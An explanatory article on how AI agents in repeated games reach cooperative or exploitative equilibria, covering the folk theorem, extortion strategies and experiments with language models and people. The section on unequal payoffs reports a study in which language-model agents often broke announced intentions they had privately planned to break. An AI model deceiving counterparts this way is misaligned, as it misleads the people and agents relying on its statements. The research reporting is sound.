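# How AI agents with different objectives reach cooperative or exploitative outcomes in repeated games

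## Repeated games and why they have so many stable outcomes

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice repeatedly, and each can base its next move on what happened before. Economists have long used repeated games to model firms that compete in one market for years, or countries that keep or break a trade agreement. The model also fits AI agents (software systems that act for a person or an organisation) whenever two of them deal with each other more than once.

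Suppose two companies have agents that exchange batches of cleaned data every morning. A careful batch takes effort, a careless one takes almost none, and neither agent can inspect what it receives until it has sent its own. Over a year, the trade could settle into careful work on both sides, careless work on both sides, or a pattern that gives one company far more than the other. Each of these can be stable, meaning that neither agent would gain by changing only its own behaviour. This follows from a result that game theorists call the folk theorem.

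### A single day's trade

The game of a single day is the stage game. Call careful work cooperation and careless work defection, and give each combination a payoff, with A's number first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If B cooperates, A gets 5 from defecting and 3 from cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 from defecting and 0 from cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

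A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can raise its own payoff by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium when the game is played once. Mutual cooperation is not one because either agent could raise its payoff to 5 by defecting.

### What changes when the agents meet again

In a repeated game, an agent's strategy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history of play. "Always defect" is such a rule, though it ignores the history. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's previous action. Grim trigger cooperates until the other agent defects, then defects forever.

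Grim trigger and tit-for-tat need memory, which not all software has. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that a policy that ignores past rounds can sustain only mutual defection in this game, while one bit of memory is enough for either strategy.

To compare strategies, we have to add up payoffs over time. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a payoff in the next round is worth relative to the same payoff now. A payoff two rounds away is weighted by δ², so a payoff of 3 in every round is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ) in total. A high δ means a patient player. δ can also stand for the probability that the game continues for another round, as in *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of language-model agents in social dilemmas. In that case, the game lasts two rounds on average when δ = 0.5 and ten when δ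 = 0.9. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, someone sets δ in a configuration file.

Now let both agents play grim trigger. As long as neither defects, each earns 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects today gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, because its partner never cooperates again. That comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

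The numerator is what a defector gains in the current round, and the denominator is that gain plus the 2 per round it loses afterwards. If mutual defection gave each player 2 instead of 1, the defector would lose only 1 per round afterwards, and the threshold would rise to two thirds.

Tit-for-tat punishes more mildly because it resumes cooperating as soon as the other agent has cooperated again. The other agent can exploit this by alternating between defection and cooperation, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a discounted total of 5/(1 − δ²). This is more than steady cooperation earns whenever δ is below two thirds.

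| Discount factor | Cooperate throughout | Defect forever | Alternate against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 5.67 | 5.95 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.67 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.81 |
| 0.8 | 15.00 | 9.00 | 13.89 |

At δ = 0.6, then, two grim-trigger agents have no reason to stop cooperating, but two tit-for-tat agents do. Garrido-Merchán uses the same arithmetic to warn that experimenters who observe defection at δ = 0.4 and cooperation at δ = 0.6 have measured the threshold of 0.5 and found out nothing about the learning algorithm.

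A higher discount factor adds equilibria to the game, but permanent defection by both players remains one of them. Against a partner that always defects, cooperating earns 0 today instead of 1 and doesn't raise later payoffs, because the partner defects regardless of the history. "Always defect" is therefore a best reply to itself at both δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.99.

This depends on the agents not knowing which round is the last. If they do know, both defect in that round because there is no future cooperation to protect. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) had language models play with the standard payoffs and found average cooperation rates of 0.89 to 0.95 through round 15, counting only valid responses. These rates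 would have contradicted the theory if the models had known that round 15 was the last, but they did not know the end point, and conditional cooperation is an equilibrium when the horizon is open.

Players can still cooperate in a game with a known end if they are unsure what kind of player they face. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) study long but finite games in which each player has a small chance of being "crazy", for instance committed to cooperating until somebody defects. A sane player then has a reason to cooperate until near the end, because defecting early would forfeit the gains from cooperating with a partner who might be committed. By varying the kind of craziness, Fudenberg and Maskin can approximate every payoff that the infinite game allows with two players.

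### Threats that an agent would carry out

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy, given what the others plan. This condition is weak in long games because it allows plans containing threats that nobody would want to carry out. If such a threat deters everyone from defecting, the punisher never has to carry it out. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that arise only when somebody makes a mistake.

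Grim trigger as described above just misses this standard. Suppose agent A defects once by accident, so B will defect in every later round. A's rule responds only to B's defections, and B has not defected yet, so under its rule A should cooperate in the next round. A would then earn 0 in that round, when it could earn 1 by defecting. The lecture notes *Repeated Games* (Ray, 2006) use a modified version in which an agent defects forever after any defection, including its own. Both agents then switch to permanent defection, which is itself an equilibrium, so neither has a reason to deviate. The threshold stays at 0.5 under this version.

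The punishment might still not happen, because the punisher also loses 2 per round. Two agents stuck at 1 each would both gain by forgiving and starting afresh, and if they foresee this, the threat stops deterring them. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) raises this objection and shows that in many games the prospect of renegotiation strictly limits the cooperation that can last. The objection is strongest when players can talk to each other after a defection, as language-model agents often can.

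### The folk theorem

To work out which long-run payoffs strategies of this kind can sustain, it helps to use averages per round. The average is the discounted total multiplied by (1 − δ), so a payoff of 3 in every round has an average of 3.

An average payoff has to be feasible, meaning the players can produce it by mixing the four cells of the table. For example, patient agents that take turns at (5, 0) and (0, 5) average about 2.5 each. On a graph with A's average on one axis and B's on the other, the feasible payoffs fill a four-sided figure with corners at (3, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1).

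No equilibrium can give an agent less than its minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as possible. The worst B can do to A is defect, and A's best response is to defect too, which gives A a payoff of 1. A can secure at least that much by defecting in every round, whatever B does.

Cut away everything at or below 1 and what remains is the region between (1, 1), (3, 3), (4.33, 1) and (1, 4.33), which includes very lopsided divisions near the last two corners. The folk theorem covers all of it. (The name comes from the fact that game theorists knew the result in the 1950s before anyone had published it.) In the form that Fudenberg and Maskin proved for two players, it runs as follows:

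For any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player strictly more than its minmax payoff, the infinitely repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs whenever the discount factor is close enough to 1.

The threshold depends on the combination; for (3, 3) it is 0.5. Players can reach such a combination exactly if they can condition their moves on a shared random draw, such as a public coin toss. Without one, they can alternate between outcomes and get as close as they like.

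The proof uses the same idea as grim trigger. The players follow a planned path that yields the desired average payoffs, and they punish anyone who deviates. In the oldest version, the others hold the deviator to its minmax payoff forever. For patient players, this loss outweighs any one-time gain from deviating, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. They need not be subgame-perfect, because punishing someone forever may leave the punishers worse off than not punishing.

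Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, avoided the problem with a gentler threat. After a deviation, the players switch permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. This needs no further enforcement, since nobody gains by departing from it. (Fudenberg and Maskin remark that Friedman was concerned only with Nash equilibrium, although his strategies are subgame-perfect.) The resulting theorem is narrower, covering only payoffs that are better for every player than some equilibrium of the stage game.

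The 1986 theorem covers payoffs down to the minmax level while keeping the threats credible. With two players, after any deviation, each holds the other to its minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the planned path. If either player stops punishing early, the punishment restarts. It must last long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, but be short enough that enduring it and then returning to the planned path is better than settling for the minmax payoff.

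With three or more players, it may be impossible for all of them to hold one another to their minmax payoffs at once. Instead, the others punish a deviator for a while and then receive a small bonus for it. This requires a condition that Fudenberg and Maskin call full dimensionality, which means roughly that one player's payoff can be raised without raising everyone else's. In their three-player example, all players always receive the same payoff, so any reward for the punishers also rewards the deviator. The minmax payoff is 0, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives less than 1/4 at any discount factor below 1.

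Ray notes that the two theorems coincide for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the minmax payoff and the payoff from mutual defection are both 1. They differ widely in another of his examples, where two players each choose among three actions. If both choose the first, they get 4 each, which is the best result in the game and its only single-round equilibrium. If both choose the second they get 2 each, and if both choose the third they get 0. The minmax payoff is 1. Friedman's theorem adds no outcomes here, because no payoff exceeds 4. Yet the players can remain at 2 each in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Both choose the second action, and after any deviation both choose the third for two rounds before returning to the second. A player who deviates during the punishment earns 1 immediately but restarts the two rounds, so deviating brings no gain once δ is at least about 0.71. Repetition can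 thus hold both players to less than they would get by playing once, which is easy to forget when the standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

These results also assume that every player sees what the others did. In the data trade, a carelessly prepared batch might look just like a carefully prepared one from a bad source. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, extend the theorem to players who see only a noisy public signal. Their central condition is that the signals make it possible to tell which player deviated. There must be action profiles at which, for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same pattern of signals as a deviation by the other.

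Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, use statistical tests to detect cheating. Their players agree on a planned mixture of actions, observe only the actions drawn, and switch to permanent punishment once a test finds strong enough evidence of cheating. One version of the test caps the chance of ever punishing an innocent partner and yields a Nash equilibrium, but it guards only against deviations that stay the same from round to round. A second version, which tests in batches, deters every kind of deviation and is subgame-perfect, but it does not cap the chance of false punishment over the whole game. Folk theorems now exist for less standard kinds of players too, including an approximate one by Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, for AI services that advise many clients.

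### From what can last to what will happen

The folk theorem permits so many equilibrium payoffs that it predicts very little. Saying that two agents "reached an equilibrium" of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma rules out only payoffs that are infeasible or below the minmax, which is why Garrido-Merchán regards the statement as almost empty. The same problem arises even when the players' interests coincide. Aumann and Sorin (1989) consider a game in which both players get 2 if they settle on one option, 1 if they settle on another, and nothing if they fail to match. Everyone would expect them to get 2 each, but 1 each is also an equilibrium.

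Experiments with language models fit this picture, since repetition alone does not consistently make them more or less cooperative. The models in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* cooperated nearly all the time. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), which gave agents different personalities and had them play several games, pairs of cooperative agents kept cooperating fully, but the other pairings generally cooperated less than in a single round. That comparison uses the last round of each interaction, when an agent that knows the end is near has the least to lose by defecting, so it may understate cooperation in earlier rounds. The folk theorem allows both results, but it would also have allowed the opposite results.

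Other factors have to determine which outcome the agents reach. These may include what the agents believe about each other and how they learn. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) predicts that agents that consider only the present round will generally fail to settle on a given cooperative equilibrium. The outcome may also depend on an external mechanism, which is a rule added to the game, such as a contract or a mediator. According to *CoopEval*, such mechanisms can support the cooperative payoff even when further rounds are unlikely. The objectives that owners write into their agents may matter too, since an agent that gives weight to its partner's payoff no longer values the outcomes at 5, 3, 1 and 0.

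## What makes an equilibrium exploitative

According to *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, most of the equilibria that repetition adds to a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma pay one player more than the other. In an exploitative equilibrium, one player takes most of the gain from cooperation, and the other complies because refusing would leave it worse off. The gain is whatever the players earn above the mutual defection payoff, which is 1 each in the data trade. "Most" has no sharp boundary, but average payoffs of 3.1 and 2.8 would clearly not qualify.

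A one-off betrayal also leaves one side with very little, but it ends the cooperation that made it possible. Suppose A sends a careless batch after months of careful ones. A gets 5 that day and B gets 0, but B then stops cooperating and both drop to 1.

Suppose B sends careful batches every day while A never does. B gets 0 per round, although it could get 1 by defecting. B is playing badly, and a better program would fix the problem. In an exploitative equilibrium, B's compliance is already its best reply to A's strategy, so replacing B's program would not help. Collusion differs from both cases because sellers who keep prices high may split the gain evenly among themselves, while the loss falls on buyers, who are not players in the game.

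### An example with payoffs of 4 and 1.5

Suppose agents A and B alternate between a round in which both cooperate and a round in which A defects while B cooperates, starting with the first. If either agent ever departs from this pattern, both defect from then on.

A earns 3, 5, 3, 5 and so on, and B earns 3, 0, 3, 0. If the players are patient, A averages about 4 per round and B about 1.5. Compared with mutual defection, A gains 3 per round and B gains 0.5, so A takes six sevenths of the combined gain.

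For this to be an equilibrium, no departure may pay, and there are four to check:

| Departure | Payoff in that round | Complying is at least as good when |
|---|---|---|
| A defects in a shared round | 5 instead of 3 | δ ≥ 0.37 |
| A cooperates in the round where it should defect | 3 instead of 5 | always |
| B defects in a shared round | 5 instead of 3 | δ ≥ 0.84 |
| B defects in the round where A defects | 1 instead of 0 | δ ≥ 0.50 |

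B's temptation in the shared round is the hardest to overcome. If B complies from that round on, it earns 3 + 3δ² + 3δ⁴ + … = 3/(1 − δ²). If it defects, it earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

4δ² − δ − 2 ≥ 0, which means δ ≥ (1 + √33)/8 ≈ 0.84.

At δ = 0.8, B would get 8.33 by complying and 9 by defecting. At δ = 0.9, it would get 15.79 by complying and 14 by defecting. Because the threat is permanent defection, the pattern is also subgame-perfect when δ is at or above the threshold.

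B is most tempted to defect in a shared round, when A cooperates. Defecting then gains B 2, and the next day's loss is nothing, because B would have earned nothing that day anyway. On the days when A defects, B can gain only 1 by defecting too, and it would forfeit the shared round due the next day.

Under equal cooperation, where the threshold was 0.5, a defector gains the same 2 but then loses 2 in every later round. Here B loses an average of only half a point per round after defecting, because it gets 1 instead of 3 in rounds when both would have cooperated, but 1 instead of 0 in the others. B must therefore care a great deal about the distant future for that loss to outweigh an immediate gain of 2. A needs less patience than under equal cooperation because it has more to lose.

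If both agents have a discount factor of 0.7, they can sustain equal cooperation but not this pattern. A harsher punishment would not change that, since permanent defection already holds B to its minmax payoff. How often A can defect is also limited. If A defects in two thirds of the rounds, B averages 1 and has no reason to comply. As A approaches that share, the discount factor B needs in order to comply approaches 1.

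B cannot escape this equilibrium on its own. Equal cooperation is also an equilibrium at δ = 0.9, but reaching it requires A to change too, and A prefers the current equilibrium. B's best chance of a better outcome is the prospect of renegotiation, which weakens the threat of permanent defection here as it does under equal cooperation. Permanent defection would reduce A's payoff by 3 per round and B's by only 0.5, so A would have more reason to offer new terms.

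### Extortion strategies

The alternating pattern needs both agents to follow the same plan. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can impose an unequal split without the other's agreement, using a strategy that remembers only the previous round. It enforces a linear relation between the long-run average payoffs:

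A's average − 1 = χ × (B's average − 1)

The number χ (the Greek letter chi) is the extortion factor. At χ = 3, whatever B gains over mutual defection, A gains three times as much. One strategy that does this has A cooperate with the following probabilities:

| Previous round (A, B) | Payoffs | (A's payoff − 1) − 3 × (B's payoff − 1) | Chance that A cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
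| A cooperated, B defected | 0, 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
| A defected, B cooperated | 5, 0 | +7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The third column measures how far a single round departs from the three-to-one split, and the fourth is built from it so that, in every row, A's chance of cooperating changes by the third column divided by 26. After mutual cooperation, that chance falls from 1 (A has just cooperated) to 11/13, a change of −4/26. After A alone defected, it rises from 0 to 7/26. Over a long game, these changes must average out to zero, because A's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever. The third column must therefore average out to zero too, whatever B does. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives this elementary proof in place of Press and Dyson's original, which works by making a determinant vanish. That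 is why the whole family is called "zero-determinant strategies".

If B always cooperates, A cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds and defects in the other 4. B then averages 21/11, or about 1.91, and A averages 41/11, or about 3.73. B can do no better against this strategy, since its full cooperation maximises both payoffs. Press and Dyson also simulated a B that has no information about A and adjusts its play in small steps that raise its payoff. Against an extortion factor of 5, all ten runs ended at A's maximum of 3.94, with 1.59 for B. As the factor grows, the best payoffs approach 4.33 for A and 1 for B, the corner of the folk theorem's region that most favours A, and B's incentive to cooperate shrinks to nothing.

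This is exploitation but not yet an equilibrium, because once B cooperates unconditionally, A could defect in every round and earn 5 instead of 3.73. Hilbe and colleagues point out that a successful extortioner therefore has to resist the temptation to do so. Patient players can sustain averages of 3.73 and 1.91 in equilibrium, but only if B's strategy punishes A for taking more. In the alternating pattern, the threat of permanent defection deters both players from deviating.

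In Press and Dyson's account, commitment holds an extortioner to its strategy. The extortioner, A, fixes its strategy and, in their image, goes to lunch. If the other player, B, believes that A is still watching and might relent, B may refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms. The interaction then resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off.

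People do resist extortion in experiments. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortionate co-players earned more than every person they faced but less than the generous co-players did, because people held back from full cooperation even though this cost them money. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and participants knew that they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than mutual cooperation would have paid. This fits the idea that people stop resisting an opponent they cannot influence, though the longer game also gave them more time to learn which choices earned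 the most.

Two extortioners do badly against each other. If each requires a gain three times as large as the other's, neither can gain anything. Both end up with a payoff of 1 because, as the table shows, neither ever cooperates again after a round of mutual defection. Sigmund and Nowak made this objection in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge. They argued that a successful strategy spreads in an evolving population and so meets copies of itself increasingly often.

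### What survives in a population

Simulations by Hilbe and colleagues support that objection. The simulated players copy strategies that earn well and occasionally try new ones. With their parameters, evolution favours extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer, where out-earning a particular rival matters more than earning a lot. In larger populations, extortioners can establish themselves among unconditional defectors, who earn no more than they do, but they then give way to more cooperative strategies.

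The result changes when the two sides come from separate populations, because extortioners then never meet their own kind. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and symbionts that adapt at different speeds. The fast-adapting symbionts gained at first, but the slower hosts eventually settled on extortion and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. This model resembles two companies' agents more closely than a single-population model does, and it favours the side that adapts more slowly.

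Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked at another part of the same family. A generous zero-determinant strategy measures payoffs from mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection, and the player using it accepts the larger share of any shortfall. With the standard payoffs and a factor of 3, the relation is

3 − A's average = 3 × (3 − B's average),

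so if B ends at 2.5, A ends at 1.5. A always cooperates after mutual cooperation and sometimes does so after mutual defection, which gives a pair stuck at 1 each a way out. Against a partner that never cooperates, A earns only 0.69 per round, less than it would get by defecting. The partner earns 2.23, however, and would get 3 by cooperating. Two generous players therefore settle at 3 each, and neither can gain by changing strategy. Unlike an extortioner and its victim, they are in equilibrium.

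Stewart and Plotkin proved that in any population of more than two players, selection favours replacing an extortionate zero-determinant strategy with some generous one. The most robust generous strategies resist replacement by any strategy, at least when selection is weak. In simulations where players could use any strategy with one round of memory, all but very small populations spent over 100 times longer near these robust strategies than expected by chance.

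These results concern long-run averages across many partners, and the ranking can reverse in a single match. In the Edge discussion, Dyson pointed to a computer tournament by Stewart and Plotkin in which a generous strategy scored high overall but won few matches, while an extortionate one won many matches but scored low. An owner who judges an agent by whether it beats its counterpart would therefore choose differently from one who looks at the total earned. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that was best in every environment.

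### Unequal payoffs between language models

Whether one language-model agent is exploiting another is an empirical question, because the agents' strategies are not published as tables of probabilities. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) put three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick) into groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, the agents took turns making non-binding announcements of their intended actions, and each then chose an action after seeing all the announcements. Afterwards, each agent rated how much it trusted the others, and its ratings were included in its next prompt. The experiment covered six games and 126 combinations of game, group and speaking order, with 20 trials of each. The prompts told all agents to maximise their own payout, so differences between models reflect their dispositions rather than their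 stated objectives.

Agents often broke their announcements, and they had usually planned to. In the conditions where this happened most, over 90% of the breaches were already in the agent's private plan. How often agents broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude agents playing with each other never did so in one game but did so 62% of the time in another.

The largest losses from misplaced trust occurred in the Diner's Dilemma, where five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner and costs 8, and a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. If all order cheap dishes, they get 3 each, and if all order expensive ones, they get 2 each. Switching to the expensive dish always gains a diner 3.8, because it adds 5 in enjoyment and only 1.2 to that diner's share of the bill. When one agent differed from the other four and announced first, the average payoffs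 per round were as follows:

| Group | The single agent | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One GPT, four Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| One Claude, four Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| One Claude, four GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to differences in how the agents interpreted the announcements. Llama agents tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, while GPT and Claude agents ordered the expensive one regardless. The gaps appeared in the first round and persisted.

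Deception alone does not explain who lost. In all-Llama groups, 98% of announcements were false, yet each agent earned 2.99 because they announced expensive dishes and then ordered cheap ones. When a Claude agent joined four GPT agents, both models mostly lied in the first round and were honest by the fourth. Trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, but every agent kept ordering the expensive dish and earning 2.

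### Equilibrium or mistake?

In the first two rows of the table, the lone Llama agents earned 0.82 and 0.02, which is below their minmax payoff. They were making a mistake, because a diner who always orders the expensive dish gets at least 2 whatever the others do.

The third row is harder to classify because everyone in it earned more than 2. The payoffs would fit a GPT agent that ordered the expensive dish in roughly three rounds out of ten while the Llama agents kept ordering cheap ones, which is close to the alternating pattern above. But this is an equilibrium only if something stops the GPT agent from taking more, and apparently nothing did. When the GPT agent announced last, it earned 6.31 and the Llama agents dropped to 1.82, below what they could have secured. This suggests that the Llama agents cooperated unconditionally and that the GPT agent in the third row had not yet taken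 all it could.

A different game in the same experiment shows why the size of a gap is a poor guide. In the El Farol Bar game, going out pays 10 if at most two of the five agents go and −5 if more do, while staying home pays 0. Shi and colleagues describe the gaps in this game as minimal, but their full results include some of the largest in the study:

- Two Claude agents among three Llama agents averaged 7.00, against about 0 for the Llama agents. Whenever both Claude agents go, staying home is a Llama agent's best reply, since a third visitor would get −5.
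- One Claude agent among four Llama agents averaged 7.40, again against about 0. Here there was room for a second visitor, so a Llama agent that went out while the others stayed home would have earned 10.

The first result is consistent with an equilibrium and the second is not, although the gaps are almost the same. Even in the first, it is doubtful that the Llama agents stayed home because going out would have been worse. In all-Llama groups, they also stayed home nearly every time and earned about 0, although two of them could have earned 10 each. The results for groups with two minority agents also need some caution. Two Llama agents among three Claude agents supposedly earned 6.95 against about 0. These numbers are nearly the same as when the models' roles were reversed, and the paper does not explain why.

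Payoff records cannot settle such cases, because an equilibrium depends on what the agents would do after moves that nobody made. Strategy-recognition methods have the same limitation. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on four standard strategies, including tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation, and used them to label the play of language models. But tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation produce identical records if the other side never defects.

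A direct test would replace one agent at a time with a script. To test the loser, an experimenter could replace one Llama agent with a script that always orders the expensive dish, leave the other four agents unchanged, and run the game long enough for any retaliation to affect the payoffs. If the script earns more than the Llama agent did, the Llama agent's restraint was a mistake. To test the winner, the experimenter could replace the GPT agent with a script that defects more often. If the Llama agents keep cooperating, the GPT agent could have earned more by being more aggressive. The results would be evidence of an exploitative equilibrium only if both scripts earned less than the agents they replaced, and even then some other change in strategy might earn more. Shi and colleagues did not run such replacements, so their experiment shows large and lasting losses but does not establish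 that the loser had to accept any of them.

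## How beliefs and learning rules select an outcome

At a discount factor of 0.9, the agents in the data trade could settle on equal cooperation, the alternating pattern with payoffs of 4 and 1.5, or permanent defection. The agents' initial beliefs about each other and how they learn afterwards can affect which of these equilibria they reach.

### How much trust cooperation requires

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player gets more in it than in any other equilibrium. If the only candidates are equal cooperation and permanent defection, equal cooperation is payoff-dominant. If the alternating pattern is also a candidate, no candidate is payoff-dominant, because A does best under the alternating pattern and B does best under equal cooperation.

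Payoff dominance also does not account for the payoff to an agent that cooperates while its partner does not. Risk dominance, which Harsanyi and Selten set out in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), accounts for this risk. In a symmetric game with two strategies, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy has the higher expected payoff for a player who thinks its partner is equally likely to choose either.

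To apply this to the repeated game, suppose each agent chooses at the outset between grim trigger and permanent defection. At δ = 0.75, the discounted totals are:

| | B plays grim trigger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays grim trigger** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| **A always defects** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

Against a grim-trigger partner, A earns 4 more by playing grim trigger than by defecting. Against a defector, A earns 1 less by playing grim trigger. If A thinks that B plays grim trigger with probability p, grim trigger is at least as good for A as defecting when 4p ≥ 1 − p, so p must be at least 0.2.

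The loss is 1 at every discount factor, because a grim-trigger player gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round and defects from then on. The gain is 3/(1 − δ) − 5 − δ/(1 − δ), or (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ), which rises with patience. Setting p times the gain equal to 1 − p gives the lowest belief at which cooperating pays:

p = (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1)

| Discount factor | Gain if the partner cooperates | Loss if it defects | Belief required |
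|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 16 | 1 | 0.06 |

Cooperation is possible once the discount factor reaches 0.5, but at that point an agent must be certain that its partner will cooperate. At 0.55, two agents could cooperate indefinitely, but each should start only if it is at least 69% confident that the other will too. Cooperation is risk-dominant only above 0.6, where 50% confidence is more than an agent needs.

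Economists sometimes call the required belief the basin measure. It assumes that players choose only between grim trigger and permanent defection, which *strategic uncertainty* (2023) calls a stark assumption. Real players have many other strategies, including ones that test a partner and then back out, so the measure is a rough guide to how risky cooperation is.

Beliefs also affect whether A tries to exploit B. At δ = 0.9, equal cooperation earns A 30 in total. If A starts the alternating pattern instead and B goes along with it, A earns 39.5. If B responds to A's first defection by defecting from the next round on, and A then does the same, A earns only 14.8. A therefore expects to gain from trying the pattern only if it thinks the probability that B will go along is at least 0.62. B would earn 15.8 by going along and 14.3 by refusing, a small enough difference to give A some reason to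 doubt that B will go along. If A expects B to refuse, it doesn't try the pattern, and the agents stay at equal cooperation.

Some outcomes attract players because they stand out, and Schelling called these focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). When Mehta, Starmer and Sugden asked people in 1990 to name a year, many gave their year of birth, but when the researchers offered money for matching an anonymous partner's answer, most people chose 1990. An equal split of the gain is an obvious focal point when the game is symmetric. It is less obvious when one company's data is worth three times as much as the other's, because dividing the work equally is then different from dividing the profit equally.

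### Experiments with people

Human players respond to the required belief, though less sharply than the theory suggests. According to *strategic uncertainty*, experiments since 2011 have found that cooperation tends to be lower when the required belief is higher. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from many experiments and also found more cooperation where an equilibrium could support it.

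However, meeting a threshold does not guarantee cooperation. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2007) followed players as they gained experience. Cooperation declined when it could not be an equilibrium, but it did not always rise when it could, or even when it was risk-dominant. People learned to cooperate when both the payoff from cooperation and the importance of the future were high enough. For the discount factors in the table above, the prospects for cooperation are poor at 0.55, uncertain at 0.65, and promising at 0.9.

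It is less clear whether the measure works for language models. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites two earlier experiments in which the probability of another round had little effect on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, though it strongly affects people. These are old models, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a model cooperates because it has weighed the future. The paper also cites a comparison of people with Q-learning programs, which estimate the value of each action by trial and error. The same economic factors governed cooperation in both, but the programs cooperated less than people when cooperation was risky.

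### What a conversation changes

Anwar and Georgalos tested whether talking can move people from one equilibrium to another when their partner is an AI. Their 234 participants each played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Most knowingly played with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but in one treatment the partner was another participant. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30, and mutual defection paid each 17. If only one player defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned 0. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 0.8. Here, the belief required for cooperation is 17/62, or about 27%.

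| Partner and conversation | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 45% |
| AI, one chat before each game | 81% |
| AI, chat before every round | 83% |
| Human, chat before every round | 69% |

Counting only the participants' own choices, one chat raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, and further chats added less than one percentage point.

The AI's opening behaviour hardly differed between treatments. Even without chat, it opened with cooperation in at least 98% of games, when a rate of 27% would have been enough to justify cooperating with it. Participants opened with cooperation in only 50% to 65% of those games. Always defecting against a partner that reciprocates would have given up 45 of an expected 150 points. Participants who could not chat learned something from experience, since joint cooperation rose from 34% in their first three games to 52% in their last three.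 A single chat produced 79% joint cooperation in the first three games.

The most natural explanation is that the chat made people as confident in the AI as its behaviour already warranted. Anwar and Georgalos similarly argue that communication works by shaping what each player expects the other to do. The sessions without chat took place at a different university from the other sessions with the AI, which weakens the comparison, but that alone is unlikely to explain an effect of 35 percentage points.

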